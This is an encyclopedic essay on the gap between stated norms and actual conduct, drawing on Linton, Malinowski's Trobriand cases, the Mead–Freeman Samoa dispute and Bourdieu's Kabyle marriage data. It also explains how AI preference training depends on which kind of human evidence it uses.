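# Ideal and real culture: the gap between the norms people state and what they do

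## What people say, what they do and what they punish

In anthropology and sociology, ideal culture is the set of rules and standards that members of a group say people should follow. Real culture is the pattern of what those members actually do. Researchers have found gaps between the two all over the world. People tend to keep some rules, break others quietly, and punish only some of the breaches they know about. The distinction also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train AI systems on records of human opinion and behaviour, and a system can learn different rules depending on which kind of record it learns from.

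The American anthropologist Ralph Linton used marriage as an example in *The Study of Man* (1936). Every society has a clear pattern for how spouses should act and feel toward each other. Couples try to follow it, at least in public, and when they depart from it in private, they hide it from the neighbours. Suppose a couple believes that spouses should speak kindly to each other but spends most evenings shouting with the windows shut. An interviewer who asks them about marriage will record the belief, while a lodger who observes them will record the shouting. A visitor who collects the street's gossip to learn what people disapprove of will record nothing about this couple, because nobody outside has heard them.

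The interviewer has recorded a stated norm, which is a rule as people put it into words when asked or when judging others. The lodger has recorded conduct, which is what people do, as observed or recorded by someone other than themselves. The visitor was looking for sanctions. A sanction is any response that shows approval or disapproval of an act, including praise, gossip and exile. If the wife tells the interviewer that she and her husband seldom quarrel, she has given a self-report, a person's own account of what they did, do or would do. A self-report is easy to mistake for a record of conduct because it describes conduct, but it is evidence of what someone said.

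Linton's book has cases in which what people say, what they do and what they punish show different things about their norms. A tribe could preserve the rules for how a war leader and his followers should behave for generations after all warfare had stopped, with old men teaching them to young men. A Polynesian who feeds whoever turns up at mealtime is acting on a value of generosity without noticing it, and an interviewer might never hear it stated as a rule. Among the Sakalava of Madagascar, by Linton's account, a first theft led to an investigation. If the thief had stolen out of need, the chief gave him land and a chance to reform. If he stole again, they speared him. Asking the Sakalava only whether stealing is wrong would not have revealed how differently they treated first and repeat thefts.

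Most sanctions are much milder than violence, and Linton later explained why mild ones can be so effective. In *The Cultural Background of Personality* (1945), based on lectures he gave in 1943, he argued that people want favourable responses from others almost all the time, and behave as if they had an audience even when alone. If someone gets what he wants by disapproved means, other people's reactions spoil it for him, but if he fails by approved means, they at least tell him he made a good try. The argument implies a problem for researchers who collect stated norms, because a respondent can win an interviewer's approval just by giving the approved answer, whatever he does in practice.

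### Where the terms come from

In 1936 Linton wrote that "ideal patterns" begin as remembered behaviour that people have tidied up and come to value. They change when behaviour changes, but usually later, so on his view a stated norm can be partly a record of what people used to do. In his example, some middle-class American women took office jobs in defiance of the accepted idea of ladylike behaviour, and once enough of them had done so, the idea expanded to include office work. Until the ideal changes, a community may tacitly permit the new behaviour while insisting that everyone will return to the proper way when conditions allow.

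Linton also thought that the gap could never close completely, because an ideal pattern assumes constant conditions and real conditions vary. The pattern for a chief and his people, for example, ignores the chief's age and health, though both affect how well he can lead. People therefore compromise between the pattern and their circumstances. Their behaviour still tends toward the pattern, even when nobody matches it.

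Linton's fuller scheme has three terms, which Sociology Guide's *Ralph Linton* lists as real culture, ideal culture and "cultural construct". Linton called the third the culture construct, and it is the observer's summary of real culture. Strictly, real culture is everything the members of a society do, and nobody can record all of it. The observer therefore watches some people on some occasions and reports what is typical. Suppose wedding guests in a town give anything from $20 to $200, and most often $50. The anthropologist's construct is that guests give $50, even though most of them may have given some other amount.

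"Real culture", as described in a book or a dataset, is therefore also an inference. The observer chose whom to watch, missed whatever people hid, and used one figure to represent a range. Even perfect observation would not settle what an act means because, as Linton wrote about personality, the same behaviour often allows several psychological interpretations. For example, a guest who gives $20 may be stingy or poor.

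Ideal culture is also a composite. Linton wrote that no one person knows all of a society's rules, so a researcher has to gather them piece by piece from different people. Edward Sapir had already warned, in *Cultural Anthropology and Psychiatry* (1932), against treating one informant's statement as the custom of the group. He thought anthropology had focused on groups and their traditions at the expense of differences between individuals.

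Clyde Kluckhohn, another American anthropologist of the period, made a related distinction between ideal patterns, which are standards, and behavioural patterns, which an observer derives from what people do. In 1952 he and Alfred Kroeber wrote that part of a culture consists of ideologies that justify or rationalise the ways of behaving people have selected, a point Linton's scheme does not emphasise. A researcher who asks about a rule may therefore collect a justification of current practice that looks much like a stated norm when written down.

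Present-day reference works do not always credit Linton with the distinction. Flynn (2021), in *Ideal and Real Culture*, traces it to the "ideal type" of the German sociologist Max Weber. This seems doubtful, because Weber's ideal type is a scholar's description of a thing in its pure form, such as a bureaucracy that runs entirely on written rules, against which real cases can be compared. Nobody has to believe that offices ought to work that way. If the ideal type resembles anything in Linton, it is the culture construct, which the observer also creates.

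One of Flynn's examples of the gap is that Americans celebrate academic success while most students never win academic honours. This is a shortfall in results and tells us little about norms, because a student who studies hard and wins nothing has broken no rule. A better example is the South African HIV research Flynn describes, which found that couples who valued trust often went without condoms although infidelity was common, and that this left women exposed to infection. These couples followed the ideal of trust in going without condoms, but often not in staying faithful. The same ideal can predict one act well and another poorly, so it makes little sense to ask in general whether a society "lives up to" its norms.

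### Approval and frequency

Social psychologists distinguish injunctive norms, which are what people in a group approve or disapprove of, from descriptive norms, which are what they commonly do. Descriptive norms belong with real culture, but injunctive norms are not quite the same as stated norms. Many drivers say that people should obey the speed limit, but few of them would scold a friend for going slightly over it. Judging by how they react, their disapproval starts somewhere above the limit. Stated norms and sanctions are both evidence of the injunctive norm, and when they conflict, a researcher has to work out why.

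The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers a similar account based on individuals' expectations and preferences. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) summarises her theory as holding that norms rest on empirical expectations (what I think others do), normative expectations (what I think others believe I should do) and conditional preferences (I prefer to comply if I hold those expectations). Anticipated approval or disapproval sustains the norm. These expectations can be wrong. A villager may believe that everyone else keeps a rule because the others, like the shouting couple who shut their windows, break it in private.

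### How an AI assistant learns from people

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. To make one, a developer starts with a neural network (a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values) and a very large body of text. The network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage, and a training program then shifts the values slightly to make the word that really came next more probable. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The training text mixes sermons and advice columns with diaries, court reports and gossip.

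People then write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. After that comes human feedback, which means ratings, comparisons or comments on AI outputs that developers use to train a model. In a common arrangement a rater sees two answers to the same request, A and B, and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is

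P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier model. This produces an aligned model, one that gives answers people approve of. Some developers train directly on the choices without a separate reward model, and some have another AI rate the answers using written principles. For mathematics and programming, developers often reward answers that a computer can check.

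Nothing in the formula depends on what the choices are evidence of. That depends on the data.

| Data | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Stated norms, or self-reports if the question is about the respondent's own acts | What respondents do |
| Ratings of AI answers | Approval or disapproval of a piece of text | How the rater treats people in the same situation |
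| Written comments | Stated norms, often with reasons | Whether the reasons given are the ones that operate |
| Logs of behaviour, such as clicks and purchases | Conduct | Whether people approve of what they did |
| Sanctions, such as bans and court rulings | Disapproval that somebody acted on | Breaches that nobody noticed or bothered to punish |

Economists would say that surveys yield stated preferences (what people say they want) and that logs yield revealed preferences (what people's choices suggest they want). Ratings don't fit neatly into either category. A rating is a sanction on the model, since the rater approves or disapproves of something it has just done, but as evidence about human life it is closer to a stated norm. A rater who marks down an answer that excuses adultery has judged a paragraph without risking anything or having to do anything about an adulterer.

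Researchers often don't examine this choice of evidence. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on socially desirable AI behaviour, published between 2022 and 2025, from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. In 75 of them the task was to optimise a system for people's preferences, and such work typically addressed values, morals and norms only indirectly, through preference ratings. Annotators also labelled what each of the 281 papers aimed to align a system to, and the most common label was "underspecified". They worked from titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may be clearer in the full text. Some researchers now train systems on sanctions as well.

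### One village, three rules

In an imaginary village of 100 adults, 95 tell a researcher that a certain act is wrong. Of the 100 adults, 40 have done it at least once. Villagers have publicly accused 3 people of it.

Most of the villagers who have done it call it wrong. Only 5 people in the village decline to call the act wrong, so even if all 5 have done it, at least 35 others have done something they condemn.

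A learner that has only the survey answers has no data on the 40 and will infer "never do this". Suppose the developer turns the answers into paired choices, with 95 people preferring the reply "it is wrong" and 5 preferring "it is fine". By the formula above, the first reply scores about 2.9 points higher. If training pushes a model hard toward high scores, the model will give the majority's reply practically every time, and its replies will no longer show that 5 people disagreed.

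From conduct alone, the learner can predict that about two adults in five do this at some point. This prediction does not say whether they should, and it becomes permission only if the developer assumes that common behaviour is acceptable. The learner's conclusion also depends on how it summarises the data. If it reports only the most common case, it will note that 60 adults have never done the act and conclude that villagers do not do it. This summary is an example of Linton's culture construct. It happens to match the stated norm, but it leaves out the 40 adults who have done the act. The figure of 40 also does not distinguish a single lapse in youth from a weekly habit.

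What a learner infers from sanctions depends on whether it also knows about the acts that went unpunished. If it is given only the 3 cases, all of which ended in public accusation, it infers "this act brings disgrace". If it is also given the 40, and assumes that the 3 accused really did it, then accusation followed for 7.5% of the people who did the act, and the rule looks more like "you can do this as long as nobody makes it public".

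The numbers do not establish even that rule, because the other 37 may have escaped accusation for different reasons. The neighbours may not know, may know and not much mind, or may mind a good deal but prefer to avoid a feud. Linton held that societies seldom need their sanctions because most people conform without feeling any compulsion. Three accusations would fit that picture well in a village where only 3 people had ever done the act, and a learner who knew only of the accusations could not tell that village from this one. Telling them apart requires finding out what the neighbours knew before each accusation and what then changed, the kind of inquiry Bronisław Malinowski made into clan incest during his fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands.

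## Clan incest in the Trobriand Islands

The Trobriands are a group of coral islands off the eastern end of New Guinea. Malinowski, a Polish-born anthropologist, lived there for two long periods between 1915 and 1918. There were four clans, and every Trobriander belonged to their mother's. A man called all the women of his clan his sisters, and the rule was that he must not marry or sleep with any of them. Anthropologists call such a rule exogamy.

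A few months into his first stay, Malinowski heard wailing and learned that Kima'i, a boy of about sixteen whom he knew, had died in the next village. He understood it to be an accident. It was his first Trobriand funeral, and he was so absorbed in the ceremony that he overlooked two odd facts. Another youth had a serious wound that nobody explained, and the village where the boy died was plainly hostile to the village where he was to be buried. Malinowski discovered only much later that the boy had killed himself, as he recounts in *Crime and Custom in Savage Society* (1926).

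Kima'i had been having an affair with his mother's sister's daughter, who belonged to his clan. People knew about it and disapproved, but only the girl's former lover, who had wanted to marry her, acted. He first threatened Kima'i with black magic, which had little effect. Then one evening he accused Kima'i of incest in front of the whole community, using insults that Trobrianders considered unbearable. The next morning Kima'i made a farewell speech in which he explained why he was going to die and hinted at who had driven him to it, which obliged his clansmen to avenge him. After his death a fight broke out, and the rival was wounded.

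The accusation cannot have told the neighbours much, since they already knew of the affair, but after it nobody could go on acting as if they didn't know. Malinowski heard of a similar case from an eyewitness. A girl named Bomawaku loved a youth of her own clan, and a suitor she did not care for found out and insulted her in public. She too killed herself. Malinowski thought the conflict between her love and the taboo would never have led to her suicide without the insult. In both stories the accuser was a disappointed suitor, and we have no reason to think that either man would have spoken up just to uphold the rule.

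### What people said when asked

When Malinowski asked about clan incest in general, Trobrianders expressed horror and told him that sores, disease and even death might follow. A visitor who left with those answers would have reported a rule that nobody dared to break, and some of Malinowski's colleagues believed in such rules. E. Sidney Hartland had written that the "savage" accepts the fetters of custom as a matter of course and never tries to break them. W. H. R. Rivers credited the Melanesians with a group sentiment so strong that they needed no definite machinery of authority. If either was right, the villagers should have turned on Kima'i as soon as they heard what he had done. Instead, somebody had to get public opinion "mobilized", as Malinowski put it.

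He collected other cases and concluded that affairs within the clan were by no means rare. If a couple were discreet and nobody wanted to make trouble, people gossiped but did nothing more. If a scandal broke, everyone turned on the pair, and insults and ostracism could drive one of them to suicide. Malinowski called public opinion lenient, "though decidedly hypocritical".

The charge of hypocrisy may be unfair. Kima'i's rival was wounded for his accusation, and others could see that. Malinowski described suicide as a permanent damper on violent language, because the dead person's kin might take revenge on whoever had given the insult. In a 1916 passage, reprinted in *Suicide as an Act of Justice; Expiation and Insult*, he had gone further and described suicide as an act of justice against a close relative who had caused offence. On either account, a villager who sincerely disapproved of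 an affair had good reason to keep quiet, so silence is weak evidence that people did not mind.

Trobrianders also had a remedy for the diseases that were supposed to follow clan incest. They performed spells and rites over water, herbs and stones, and considered the remedy practically infallible when done correctly. This was the first "system of evasion" that Malinowski came across. He concluded that fear of supernatural punishment could not enforce the rule by itself, because anyone who knew the right magic could expect to escape. He also thought people could hardly be following tradition automatically when both the rule and the way around it were traditional. Other examples he found were traditional magic for making a married woman commit adultery and a payment that a dead man's kin could accept instead of avenging him.

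The counter-magic is good evidence that Trobrianders expected clan incest to occur and believed it was dangerous, since people who expected no breaches, or thought them harmless, would have had no use for the herbs.

Trobrianders disapproved more strongly the more closely the couple were related. Under the stated rule, every woman of a man's clan was his sister, but people regarded sex with an actual sister as an almost unthinkable crime, though Malinowski adds that this does not mean it never happened. Sex with a first cousin on the mother's side, as in Kima'i's case, was a very serious offence. Sex with a distant member of the clan was a minor offence that people easily forgave, and adventurous young men found it especially exciting. Malinowski thought that anthropologists who took the rule literally and treated the clan as a single group of brothers and sisters had mistaken a native fiction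 for fact.

Trobrianders kept the rule best in marriage, where everyone could see whether they kept it. Malinowski knew of only two or three existing marriages within a clan, even though he thought that colonial rule had relaxed the old law. The most notorious was between Modulabu, the headman of a large village, and Ipwaygana, a woman with a reputation as a witch. The small number of these marriages is probably the most solid fact he gives about obedience to the rule. A couple can hide an affair much more easily than a marriage, so an observer who finds few marriages within the clan can be fairly sure that few exist.

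A man could also be punished for something that most people did not condemn. Trobrianders attributed every serious illness and death to black magic, and shortly after a burial they would dig up the body and look for marks that showed why a sorcerer had killed the man. Swellings like the beams of a rich storehouse meant that he had decorated his house too ambitiously. Lumps shaped like taro, a root vegetable, could mean that his gardens had been too splendid. In both cases people supposed that the chief had taken offence and paid the sorcerer. Often they found no marks or disagreed about them, and the dying man had usually named a suspect already, so the examination tended to confirm what everyone believed. But these faults were enviable, and according to Malinowski they gave the dead man a certain glory. A list of the offences for which men had supposedly died would therefore be a poor guide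 to what Trobrianders thought was wrong.

### The chief's favourite son

In Malinowski's second case, the most powerful man in the district had to yield to the rule. This makes it harder to believe that stated rules were mostly for show until a jealous man used them, as the story of Kima'i might suggest.

Under what Malinowski called mother-right, a Trobriand child was related only to its mother and her kin. Rank, land and office passed through women, so a man's heir was his younger brother or his sister's son, and his own son was legally a stranger to him. But a wife lived in her husband's village, so fathers brought up their sons and became attached to them. Malinowski called this attachment father-love. The law required a boy to leave at puberty for the village of his mother's brother, but the father, the son and the uncle generally all preferred that the boy stay.

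Trobrianders had respectable ways for a father to keep his son with him. The accepted pretext was that the son could better supply his father's yam-house from close by, a duty he performed in his maternal uncle's name. The father then gave him garden plots, a place in his canoe and fishing rights, and often valuables and magic that rightfully belonged to the father's heirs. The heirs would eventually inherit such things but had to pay to get them during the father's lifetime, while the son got them free.

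The cleverest arrangement was for a man to marry his son to his sister's daughter, and he could ask for the girl to be promised when she was born. A chief's heir is his sister's son. If the chief's own son marries the heir's sister, he gains a wife who belongs to the village, and through her a lasting right to live there. Their children take her clan, which is also the chief's, so the chief's grandchildren become his legal kin. The heir, who has the most to lose from the son's presence, becomes his brother-in-law and has a duty to supply the couple with food.

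In Omarakana, the capital, the paramount chief To'uluwa favoured his son Namwana Guya'u, who had a long-running quarrel with the chief's nephew Mitakata. Around 1915 the quarrel came before the resident colonial official, who sent Mitakata to prison for about a month. That night Mitakata's eldest brother Bagido'u, the heir apparent, stood in front of his hut and publicly told Namwana Guya'u to leave. He called him a stranger who had eaten their food, sailed in their canoe and built on their soil, and had now harmed them with lies. A sister and another kinsman repeated the formula of expulsion, and nobody answered.

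Namwana Guya'u left before morning for his mother's village, a few miles away. His father stayed in his hut for three days and came out looking older. The father's affection was all for his son, but he could not cancel the exile, because his own kinsmen had acted within their rights. When Malinowski returned in 1917, the son was still living in his mother's village, though he often came back to attend on his father.

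If Malinowski had ignored what people said and only logged who lived where and who used which land, after a year he would have had good evidence that a chief's son could live in his father's village and share in its wealth. He would have had no warning of what happened that night, though any adult in the village could have told him the rule that explained it.

The rule also influenced everyday behavior. Fathers needed a pretext for keeping their sons, and they arranged marriages between cousins partly to give those sons a right to stay. When a father died, his son had to return almost everything to the heirs.

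But the heirs did not always enforce this law. In the village of Kasanai, a dead chief's son lived on peacefully, performed most of the communal magic and got along very well with his father's successor. In Kavataria, next to the mission and the government station, a chief's son named Dayhoya had completely displaced the rightful heirs, with the help of Europeans who thought it natural for sons to inherit. Malinowski's general claim was that strict law prevailed once somebody openly invoked it. Dayhoya's case suggests that this holds only when the people who invoke the law have more power behind them than the people who ignore it, a condition Malinowski could have put more plainly. Even in Omarakana, the heirs had for years let Namwana Guya'u live where he had no right to live, and they expelled him only after he had helped to put one of them in prison.

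### One law or several

Many later specialists in the anthropology of law were unconvinced by Malinowski's account. In *Bronislaw Malinowski and the Anthropology of Law*, Ledvinka (2016) collects their objections and answers most of them.

Critics objected most often to Malinowski's definition of law. He had looked for law in the obligations that people could not shirk without suffering for it later, and he paid much attention to reciprocity, the give and take that makes each side depend on the other. Robert Redfield thought this definition so broad that it included every kind of personal motive. E. Adamson Hoebel complained that Malinowski exaggerated reciprocity and disliked coercion, and he described the second half of the book, with its suicides and exiles, as a patchwork of disorders that ruffled an idyllic picture. Isaac Schapera found inconsistencies and contradictions in Malinowski's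 statements about law.

Ledvinka replies that Malinowski never made reciprocity the essence of law, but listed it as one of several binding forces, including publicity and ambition. Ledvinka also thinks that Hoebel misread the second half of the book, which contains its main discoveries. The cases support Ledvinka on this point. Nobody in Omarakana used force against Namwana Guya'u, and no court ordered him to leave, but a definition of law that excluded his expulsion would miss something that every Trobriander recognised as binding.

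In 1948 the Dutch anthropologist J. P. B. de Josselin de Jong made a more awkward criticism, that Malinowski's description of the Trobriands confirmed the view of savage law it was supposed to refute. The criticism has some force. Kima'i carried out his own punishment. Namwana Guya'u left the same night, and Malinowski says that any other response to the formula was unthinkable. This looks much like the submission to custom that Hartland described. But Hartland's theory does not explain why both young men had disregarded the rule for some time, with their neighbours' knowledge, and gave way only after an opponent with a grievance had spoken.

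Leopold Pospíšil argued that Malinowski had failed to see that one society can contain several legal systems. Ledvinka points out that Malinowski said almost exactly this when he described Trobriand law as a number of more or less independent systems, only partly adjusted to one another. Ledvinka instead criticizes Malinowski for calling mother-right "strict law" and father-love mere "legalized usage", as if mother-right were the ideal and father-love what people did in practice. Father-love looks like a departure from the law only to someone who has already sided with mother-right.

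Malinowski says that tradition sanctioned a father's gifts to his son and that the community regarded them as the most natural course. If Trobrianders thought that a good father provides for his son, then a chief who did so followed one norm by breaking another. Clan incest is different, because nobody seems to have told Malinowski that a man ought to sleep with his clan sisters. Treating both cases as the same kind of gap between ideal and real culture confuses breaking a rule with choosing between two conflicting rules.

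Ledvinka's criticism does not show that the two systems were equal, though. Father-love usually guided conduct, but it carried no authority in an open dispute. To'uluwa's nephews had a formula that could remove his son from the village overnight, and To'uluwa had nothing comparable to use against them.

### Boasts as evidence

In a footnote Malinowski describes Melanesians trying to make sense of white men. Missionaries had taught them brotherly love, and government officials had forbidden them to fight or kill. Then planters, traders and labourers brought stories of the First World War, in which white men were said to kill as many of their own kind in one day as there were people in several of the largest Melanesian tribes combined. Malinowski's friends concluded that the white man was a tremendous liar, but they could not decide whether he was lying about his morals or bragging about his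 wars.

They had a stated norm and a report of conduct, but could not observe either the preaching or the fighting at home. We know that the reports of slaughter were true, but it was sensible for them to suspect exaggeration, since men do exaggerate what they have done in war.

They could have raised the same doubt about Malinowski's own evidence. He criticised "hearsay anthropology", in which a visitor collects answers through an interpreter and treats them as a description of how people live. When a man is asked what he would do, Malinowski wrote, "he answers what he should do". His remedy was to live in the village and watch. But a secret affair is hard to observe, and Malinowski does not claim to have observed one. He says that most of his informants admitted to adultery or clan incest, and even boasted about it, and that he had many well-attested cases on record. He does not say how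 many, or what made them well attested. He learned only afterwards that Kima'i's affair had long been tolerated, from people who by then knew how it had ended.

Much of what Malinowski presents as real culture was self-report, which may have overstated how often men broke the rule. Men may have invented some of the affairs they bragged about, whereas the solemn condemnations of incest that he distrusted may have concealed real ones. Even if the boasts were false, they show that these men expected at least some listeners to be impressed, so breaking the rule could apparently win approval among young men.

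Annette Weiner, an anthropologist who worked in the islands decades after Malinowski, often heard Trobrianders complain that he had exaggerated "free love". She also noted that educated Trobrianders had by then adopted many Western values, so their complaints are not neutral evidence of how their grandparents lived.

Such talk can mislead badly, as it has in Samoa, a Polynesian society far to the east. When Robert Maxwell tried to study sexual attitudes there in the 1960s, he regularly heard men tell stories of conquest that turned out to be entirely untrue. In December 1927, a court there had convicted a young man for falsely claiming to have slept with a local girl.

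### The dispute over Samoa

Margaret Mead, an American anthropologist, worked in Samoa in 1925 and 1926, mostly on the remote island of Ta'ū. In her best-selling *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she described adolescence there as easier than in America, and wrote that many Samoan girls had love affairs before they married. In 1983 Derek Freeman, an anthropologist who had lived in Samoa and held a Samoan title, published a book attacking her. He wrote that Samoans were strict Christians with a cult of virginity much older than the missions, and that brothers watched over their sisters and sometimes beat the men they found with them. In one case from 1959, a youth went to prison for six weeks for breaking the jaw of a man who had sat under a tree with the youth's sister one evening.

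Mead tabulated 25 adolescent girls and, by Freeman's count, listed 13 of them, just over half, as having no sexual experience with the opposite sex. In 1967 Freeman and his wife surveyed a village on another island and classed 30 of 41 adolescent girls, or 73%, as virgins. A difference this large would turn up by chance in roughly one comparison in ten even if the two groups were alike. The groups also lived four decades apart.

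Neither table records observed conduct. Freeman had one set of data that depended less on what girls would admit. He worked back from the births of children to 25 women whose own birth dates were known, and found that 12% of the women had conceived before the age of seventeen and a half. Birth dates are hard to fake, but this method misses affairs that led to no child.

Judging by the figures, Mead and Freeman seem to have disagreed less about conduct than about which part of Samoan life to call real. Freeman wrote mainly about what Samoans said and punished, and Mead about what girls did when they could. Penelope Schoeffel and Malama Meleise'a, who worked in Samoa in the 1970s, reported that love affairs like those in Mead's book were not uncommon but were kept secret, and that families punished them severely if they became public. Malinowski had said much the same of the Trobriands. The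 Samoan ideal also differed for men and women. A young man was expected to guard his own sisters, but he gained prestige by seducing other people's sisters.

Freeman thought instead that Mead had believed a joke. In 1987 a film crew recorded Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, then 86, who with her friend Fofoa had travelled with Mead for ten days in March 1926. She said that when Mead asked what they did at night, she and Fofoa pinched each other and replied that they spent the nights with boys. Freeman arranged two more interviews, in 1988 and 1993, and announced that Mead's whole account of Samoan sexuality came from this prank.

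Freeman had published less than a page from more than 140 handwritten pages of interview material. Shankman (2013), in *The "Fateful Hoaxing" of Margaret Mead*, went through the rest. After the passage that Freeman quoted, Fa'apua'a talked at length about how reluctant Mead had been to give gifts on ceremonial occasions. The interviewer then asked whether Mead had asked if the two women had sex with boys, and Fa'apua'a answered, "Absolutely not." Freeman left out this answer and her 1988 denial that she had told Mead that unmarried girls slept with many different young men.

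The interviews had other defects. The interviewer in 1987 was Fofoa's son, a senior official who believed that Mead had insulted his mother, and he told Fa'apua'a that the purpose was to correct Mead's lies. Fa'apua'a's memory was also unreliable. She recalled seeing Mead during Mead's 1971 visit to Samoa, but she was living in Hawaii at the time, and she first placed the joking on a different island from the one in Freeman's account. She swore to the truth of the 1987 interview almost six months later, in a statement written in English, which she said she did not read.

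Shankman concludes that there is no compelling evidence of a hoax. He cites Martin Orans, who searched Mead's field notes and found no information that came from Fa'apua'a. This seems decisive against Freeman's version, since a joke that left no trace in the notes or the book can hardly be the book's source.

Fa'apua'a's denials don't necessarily show how Samoan girls behaved. In 1926 she had been a taupou, a ceremonial virgin whom a high chief had appointed to represent the village. When the interviewer suggested that perhaps she had always been out at night, she asked how that could be, since it would have disgraced someone of her rank. She may well have been telling the truth, but she cited a rule as her reason, and she was speaking on camera to her friend's son.

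Mead relied on what other people told her, chiefly the 25 girls and some adults, including men. One of these men, a young schoolteacher named Andrew Napoleon, told the same film crew in 1987 that he had told Mead the truth when he said that he and other young men had a number of girlfriends. By then he was an old man describing the conquests of his youth, much like the Trobrianders who boasted to Malinowski.

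## Cousin marriage in Algeria and disputes in Botswana

In both of Malinowski's main Trobriand cases, the man who cited the rule stood to gain from it. Kima'i's rival wanted the girl, and Bagido'u wanted his uncle's son out of the village. Each man needed an existing rule to get his way. The British anthropologist Edmund Leach built a general theory on observations of this kind in *Political Systems of Highland Burma* (1954), a study of the Kachin in the hills of northern Burma.

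Kachin described two ideal kinds of society. In gumsa society, hereditary chiefs ranked above everyone else and could claim a thigh of any animal their people killed. In gumlao society, no lineage ranked above another and nobody owed a chief meat. Real communities seldom matched either model for long, and some moved from one toward the other. Leach concluded that people used these models as a language for making claims. An ambitious man with a plausible ancestor could talk like a gumsa chief, and neighbours who did not want to give him meat could answer in gumlao terms. Rival families told different versions of the same ancestral story, each suiting its teller, and Leach saw no point in asking which was correct.

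On this view, people use a stated rule as a resource to demand, refuse or justify something. Some scholars take the simpler view that the rule is a society's plan, which people mostly follow, so that breaches are of secondary interest. A cynic would take another simpler view, that the rule is a cover for self-interest. The three views predict different conduct. If the rule is a plan, most people who can follow it will do so, and others will correct those who don't. If it is only a cover, people will do exactly what they would have done without it and then describe their conduct favourably. If it is a resource, people will cite it selectively, but they will also go to some trouble to arrange their affairs so that they can cite it, because a claim that nobody could accept is useless.

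### Marrying the father's brother's daughter

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu did fieldwork around 1960 among the Kabyle, a Berber people of northern Algeria who trace descent through men. He reports in *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1977) that the marriage they praised most was between a man and his father's brother's daughter. Anthropologists call her a parallel cousin because the two parents who link the couple are of the same sex. The Kabyle said that marrying her was like having "honey in your mouth". In their view, a wife from elsewhere would think her own ancestors nobler than her husband's, but a cousin had the same grandfather and would put up with hardship without complaint. Men also said that every boy had a right to his parallel cousin.

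Other sayings were less enthusiastic. According to one proverb, a man must marry this cousin even if nobody else wants her. According to another, people will laugh at a father who finds a stranger for his son to marry and leaves his own brother's daughter unmarried. In a Kabyle poem from an 1867 collection, the speaker begs God for protection from such a marriage.

Few men actually married a parallel cousin. Bourdieu reports that of 218 men from a large family in the village of Aghbala, only 4%, about nine men, did so in their first marriage, and another 2% married some other cousin within the lineage. Two thirds of the marriages were within the tribe of nine villages, mostly with families that already had regular dealings with the groom's. A further 26% were with people outside the tribe but renewed ties that the family had kept up through earlier marriages, funerals and visits.

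These figures are less reliable than they look. Bourdieu points out that people remember marriages within the lineage better than distant ones, and forget whole branches that died out, so genealogies probably overstate how often cousins married. The rate also depends on who counts as a cousin. In a 1962 article on Arab marriage, Jean Cuisenier put parallel-cousin marriages at about a third of the total and proposed a model in which one of two brothers marries inside the group to hold it together and the other marries outside to gain allies. Bourdieu thought that the figure would no longer fit the model if Cuisenier defined parallel-cousin marriage a little more strictly or loosely. He also came to doubt that such rates measured a single thing, because a distant cousin who lives in the same undivided household may be closer in practice than a first cousin whose father took his share of the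 land years ago.

Even an exact rate would need something to compare it with. Suppose that one Kabyle man in four had an unmarried parallel cousin of the right age, and that each man could choose among 50 women. If men chose at random, 0.5% of them would marry a parallel cousin. A rate of 4% would then be eight times the random rate, but it would also mean that only 16% of the men who could follow the rule did so. A reader could cite the first comparison to show that the preference mattered and the second to show that it hardly did. Bourdieu does not give the numbers of available cousins needed to decide which comparison is closer to the truth.

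### One marriage with two routes

Bourdieu explains the gap mainly by distinguishing two uses of relatives. Official kin are the relatives who hold the positions of honour in the family tree, traced through men, and a family displays them when it presents itself to others. Practical kin are the relatives a family keeps up dealings with and turns to when it wants to get something done. In his account, practical kin arrange the marriages that official kin celebrate.

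A Kabyle match might begin with an old woman or a midwife who was used to travelling between villages. She could raise awkward subjects, such as money or the bride's future relations with her mother-in-law, and if the talks failed, the family could disown her. An elder brother and a maternal uncle of the groom might then make a formal request. On later visits a paternal uncle came with local notables, and finally the father came himself. By the time the families announced the match, grander relatives had replaced the people who had arranged it. A wedding guest would have seen a marriage between two lines of men and might not have known that a woman had started the talks.

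Men and women could also describe the same couple's relationship differently. Zoubir and Aldja, a couple in one of Bourdieu's genealogies, had ancestors who had already married within the family. Zoubir's grandfather on his father's side had a brother, and this brother had a daughter and a son. The daughter married Zoubir's father, who was her parallel cousin, and became Zoubir's mother. The son became Aldja's father. Anyone who wanted to say how Zoubir was related to his wife therefore had a choice of routes:

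- Through the men: Zoubir, his father, his father's father, that man's brother, the brother's son, Aldja.
- Through his mother: Zoubir, his mother, her brother, Aldja.

Zoubir and his wife Aldja were related in two ways. Aldja's father was a cousin of Zoubir's father in the male line. Kabyle treated such a man much like a father's brother, so the couple could pass as parallel cousins, whose marriage everybody praised. Aldja was also, by a shorter route, the daughter of Zoubir's mother's brother, and there was no proverb recommending that kind of marriage. According to Bourdieu, the tie through Zoubir's mother led to the marriage, but propriety required people to trace the relationship through the men. Women could trace it through the mother among themselves, and so could a woman talking with her own family at home.

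Zoubir's mother's side had its own interest in such a match. A Kabyle wife entered her husband's house as an outsider, and a daughter-in-law from her own family would strengthen her position there. Her husband had the opposite interest, since a match with his brother's daughter would strengthen the men of his line. A marriage like Zoubir's could satisfy the wife and still bring her husband public credit. An anthropologist who collected the genealogy from men would record the marriage as following the rule.

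Leach had written in 1962 that any viable system must leave an area where people can make choices and "manipulate the system" to their advantage. Bourdieu objected that this still divides conduct into rule and exception. Zoubir's marriage fits this objection well, because his family chose which of two true descriptions to give and did not need a gap in the rules.

Kabyle could see through one another's descriptions. In one large household, a branch with many men arranged for its youngest son, Belaid, to marry Yasmina, his second cousin in the male line. Her father, Youcef, had more land but little influence. The heads of the household did not consult him, and Youcef's wife protested in vain. Outsiders could admire the family for honouring tradition while knowing that its stronger branch had married into the branch with more land.

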